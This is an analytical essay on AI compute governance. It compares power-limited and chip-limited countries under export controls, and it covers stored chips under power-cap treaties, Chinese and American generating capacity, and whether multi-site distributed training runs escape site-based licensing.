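usable compute = the smaller of (chips × output per chip) and (power × output per watt)

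Power here means everything a site draws, including cooling. The formula leaves out memory, which often keeps a chip well below its rated speed, but it is good enough to work out when an export ban reduces a country's compute.

### A country short of power and a country short of chips

Suppose two countries have a million AI chips each. The country short of power has 1 GW for AI and owns Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) gives figures for a rack of 72 of these chips, which does 360 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and draws 196 kW including all overheads, or 5 quadrillion operations and 2.7 kW per chip. The country short of chips has 10 GW and makes its own chips, which resemble Huawei's 910C. Each does about 1.6 quadrillion operations a second and draws about 2 kW, going by SemiAnalysis' comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's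 systems.

| | Country short of power | Country short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power for AI | 1 GW | 10 GW |
| What its chips could do (quintillion operations a second) | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| What its power could support | 1,840 | 7,800 |
| Usable compute | 1,840 | 1,600 |
| Chips with no power | about 633,000 | none |

If exporters had sold half as many chips to the country that is short of power, its usable compute would be the same, because the 500,000 Blackwells it received would still need more electricity than it has. The same cut would halve compute in the country that is short of chips.

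Exporters could still hurt the country short of power by refusing to sell it efficient chips. If it had to fill its gigawatt with chips like the 910C, its compute would fall from 1,840 to about 780, and it would have no power to run more of them.

The country short of chips has more to lose from a ban. A million imported Blackwells would raise its compute from 1,600 to 6,600, and it has the electricity to run them all. It would have to make about 4.9 million of its own chips to use all of its 10 GW. Even if it did, filling the same buildings with Blackwells instead would more than double its compute.

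In practice, the shift from chips to electricity as the limit is gradual. A chip's power use rises faster than its speed, because higher speeds need a higher voltage, so an owner short of power can run more chips more slowly and do more computation with the same electricity. NVIDIA's design with 400,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt relies on this. Extra chips are therefore still useful to a country short of power, though less so than to one with power to spare.

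### Speed limits and efficiency limits

A buyer with a fixed amount of electricity cares most about output per watt, which the American export rules do not measure. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Nvidia's H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt and Meta's MTIA, a much smaller and slower chip, at up to 2.1 trillion. A limit on total speed would block the H100 before the MTIA, although a buyer short of power would prefer the MTIA.

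The existing chip limits work as a rough control on efficiency, because the fastest chips usually come from the newest factories and do more calculation per watt. By Epoch AI's power figures, a gigawatt of H200s, which officials may license for China, does about 60 per cent as much calculation as a gigawatt of Blackwells, which they normally refuse to license. A country with one gigawatt and no access to Blackwells could not make up the difference by buying more H200s.

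An explicit limit on output per watt would be harder to enforce than a limit on speed. A manufacturer could configure a chip to run fast and hot, which would lower its measured efficiency enough to pass, and the buyer could then slow it down and recover much of the lost efficiency. Officials would have to test each chip across its range of speeds or require the manufacturer to lock the settings.

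Efficiency controls would also hurt the wrong countries if China is the target. They hurt buyers who are short of electricity, such as Singapore and Ireland. China has more electricity than its chips can use, so limiting the number and speed of chips it can buy would still constrain it more than limiting their efficiency.

### Chips waiting for power

Companies already hold some chips that they cannot switch on. In late 2025 Satya Nadella complained that Microsoft had chips in stock that it could not plug in, TechRadar reported. In October 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 relayed a Business Insider report, based on internal Amazon documents, that Amazon was keeping Nvidia GB300 racks (the newest Blackwell model) in warehouses because the data centres they were meant for had room for more racks but not enough power.

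Amazon expected about $5 billion of these racks in August and about $3 billion each month after that. It had also begun taking ownership of racks before they reached a data centre, reportedly because it feared competitors would get them first. A spokesperson said keeping hardware near a site until the power is ready is good business practice.

Epoch AI puts the price of the previous Blackwell rack at about $3 million. At that price, $3 billion buys 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, which would need almost 200 MW. The newer racks probably cost more, which would make the true number lower. The documents list deliveries but not racks in storage, so Amazon could be holding a few weeks' supply or several months'. Some delay is normal, since building work, grid permits and chip deliveries rarely finish together.

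Stored chips matter for a treaty that limits only electricity. If such a treaty held the country short of power to its 1 GW, the country could still legally keep its 633,000 spare Blackwells. Running them would take another 1.7 GW. One aluminium smelter in Bahrain uses about 1.6 GW, so a government could free nearly that much by closing one large factory. If the chips were already installed and networked, and did useful work 30 per cent of the time, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 hours. China's draft export controls start at that size.

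The government would first need a building with enough transformers and liquid cooling for all those chips. Building one would take months or years unless the government had prepared it in advance, so inspectors could look for finished halls with far more cooling and transformer capacity than the treaty allowed them to use.

Chips in storage would be harder to find, because they use no electricity and give off no heat, so utility records and satellite images of cooling equipment would miss them. Only sales records, memory shipments or a register of chips would account for them, so a cap on power would still need a count of chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover stored chips, since its limits apply whether or not a chip is running.

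### A gigawatt five years from now

A fixed cap on power also allows more compute as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 per cent a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26 per cent a year. It expects the improvement to continue, partly because developers are moving to number formats with fewer bits. The last column of the table gives the cap that would hold compute at its starting level if efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year.

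| Years after the cap starts | Compute from 1 GW, at 40% a year | Compute from 1 GW, at 26% a year | Cap needed to hold compute level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 714 MW |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 510 MW |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 364 MW |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 260 MW |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 186 MW |

The owner gets the full 5.4-fold gain only by replacing every chip with the newest model. An owner who replaced a fifth of the site's chips each year, measured by power, would have about 3.1 times the original compute after five years. If a treaty also stopped the sale of new chips, the site would gain nothing from better hardware, so a power cap and a chip control work much better together than either does alone.

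Even a fixed cap on power would slow AI development a great deal. Compute for the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year. A developer with constant power could increase it by only 40 per cent a year, or by 54 to 68 per cent if training runs also lengthened by 10 to 20 per cent a year, as Epoch AI expects. Over five years, compute would grow at least 1,000 times on the old trend, but only nine to 13 times under the cap, even with the longer runs.

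Better training methods would loosen a cap on electricity faster than better chips would. On the current software trend, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 23 in three years, while the computing that chips do per watt rises by a factor of only 2.7. Together, these gains would let one gigawatt do training that takes about 60 GW today, though uncertainty in the software trend means the figure could be anywhere from 16 to 400 GW.

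Governments could write into the treaty a cap on electricity that falls by about 29 per cent a year to offset better chips. Owners would then have to switch off working equipment every year unless they had bought new chips. A limit on computing power would be easier to defend because it would not need to fall as hardware improved, but inspectors would have to know which chips each site contained.

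### Who has the electricity

China adds far more generating capacity than the United States. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) puts China's total at 3.89 terawatts at the end of 2025, up 16.1 per cent in a year, and Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) reports 4.16 terawatts by the end of October 2026. The American figures are a forecast by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). In *Great Power Competition*, McGeady and Riess list projects in the United Arab Emirates.

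| Country and period | Capacity added | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | about 540 GW | 315 GW solar, 119 GW wind |
| China, 12 months to October 2026 | about 410 GW | about 186 GW solar, 118 GW wind |
| United States, 2025 | 53 GW | not broken down |
| United States, 2026 (planned) | 86 GW | 44 GW solar, 24 GW batteries, 12 GW wind |
| United Arab Emirates (projects, with no yearly rate) | 6 GW | 5 GW gas, 1 GW solar with storage |

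The Chinese figures are net growth, while the American ones count new plants without subtracting closures, so the gap is slightly wider than it looks. Excluding batteries, which only store electricity, new American generation in 2026 is about 62 GW.

Comparing countries by gigawatts of capacity overstates China's electricity supply, however. Wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of its capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 per cent of its output that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced less than a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other capacity.

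Thermal plants, mostly coal, are a fairer basis for estimating how many chips China could power, because data centres run day and night. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that thermal capacity grew 6 per cent in 2025, to just over 1,500 GW, an increase of about 85 GW. At 2 kW per chip, the increase could run about 42 million of Huawei's Ascends, 28 times Epoch AI's estimate of the company's 2026 output. Chinese power plants also ran for an average of 2,406 hours between January and October 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Some of that fall comes from the growing share of solar, which produces nothing at night, but nothing in these figures suggests that China is running out of power.

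An American power shortage would weaken CNAS's argument that every chip sold to China is one that an American or allied company goes without. American companies would lose nothing when Nvidia exported a chip they could not power, and Nvidia would have more reason to ask for a licence. Each exported chip would also do more to close the gap in computing power, because China could switch it on at once and American companies could no longer respond by buying more chips.

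Other countries with spare power would become more attractive as hosts. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 10 GW. McGeady and Riess calculate that a one-gigawatt data centre running at 70 per cent of capacity uses about 6 terawatt-hours a year, so those exports could supply nearly 15 such centres. The Emirati company G42 plans to bring the United Arab Emirates' data-centre capacity to 5 GW, as much as the country's whole gas expansion. The Emirates are hot, and one survey found that cooling takes more than 40 per cent of the electricity that data centres there use, which would leave less than 600 MW of each gigawatt for the computers.

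France and the Emirates would still need foreign chips, so Washington would keep part of its influence. It could no longer limit a host's compute by capping the number of chips, but chipmakers would still determine much of a chip's output per watt. The host government would decide how much power the site got and on what conditions, unless the operator generated its own. In countries short of power, the chip exporter and the host would therefore share control.

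Countries that host data centres may not want to use the control that electricity gives them. To attract data centres, France promises stable prices, faster permits and 2 per cent more generation each year, and the Emirates offer cheap energy. Governments usually become strict when electricity runs short, as in Ireland, where the grid operator stopped approving new data centres around Dublin until 2028. A country with plenty of power has the most to offer AI companies and the least reason to turn them away, so a coalition of exporters would be asking it to give up income for the sake of a safety rule.

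### One training run on many sites

Licensing sites works best if a very large training run needs a very large site. Epoch AI tested that assumption on paper in October 2025 by designing a 10 GW training run with no single large campus.

The design places data centres next to 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 MW to spare, and joins them in a ring with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Together they would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. In 100 days, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as large as the largest run at the time.

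Each site would keep a complete copy of the model. At every step the sites would divide up a batch of text, and each would calculate how its share should change the model's parameters. They would then combine the results over the fibre, so that every copy changed in the same way. The calculation for one step takes about five seconds. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, each site has to send its neighbour about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits) of results. A connection of 6 petabits a second would do that in about 190 milliseconds, and travel time through the fibre adds 24 milliseconds.

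Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last only about five days longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion for the buildings, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

Nobody has trained a model this way at that scale. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart, but the model in the design is about 200 times larger. The power supply is also less certain than the network. Epoch AI chose the power stations because they are idle for much of the year, but it doubts that these ones could provide that much capacity.

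Companies would still rather build one big campus if they could get the power, because splitting a training run means more permits, more equipment that can fail and more complicated software. A future training method might also need to send more data between sites than the fibre can carry. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also describes Microsoft and Google building linked gigawatt data centres, which could split a 10 GW run into ten parts.

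A rule that applied only to sites above 1 GW would miss all 23 sites in the design. Regulators would have to count together the sites that one developer uses for the same run, as the American rule on rented compute already does for data centres that share work over a network. Cutting off one site would not stop the run, because the largest has about 8 per cent of the total power and the developer could move its work to the others.

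The sites would still be easy to find. The smallest draws about 300 MW, 30 times the power draw at which researchers have reliably identified data centres in satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracker already covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites.

Hiding the run would require much smaller sites, which the network makes difficult. Each Blackwell rack has external connections for 28.8 terabits a second, and a site needs 12 petabits a second to serve its two neighbours in the ring. That takes about 420 racks, which draw around 80 MW and would have no connections left for traffic inside the site. A developer could use smaller sites by training a smaller model or compressing the results before sending them. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the largest models. At 10 gigabits a second, the largest model for which a site could exchange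 results in one second has only about 560 million parameters.

Who owns the data centres could matter more to regulators than how many there are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates runs that one organisation coordinates across many sites, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from runs in which many independent contributors supply the computers, such as INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI's design has one owner, who could apply for a single licence covering every site. Similarly, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears of losing oversight overstated, because only around a dozen companies would own the data centres even if there were more sites.

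Their answer is weaker when the owner builds in several countries. Oceans are a barrier for now, because MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits a second, a thirtieth of what each link in the design needs. But neighbouring countries in the Gulf or mainland South-East Asia could lay fibre over land. A company could then keep its site in each country below that country's licensing threshold, and no regulator would know the run's full size unless the governments shared their records.
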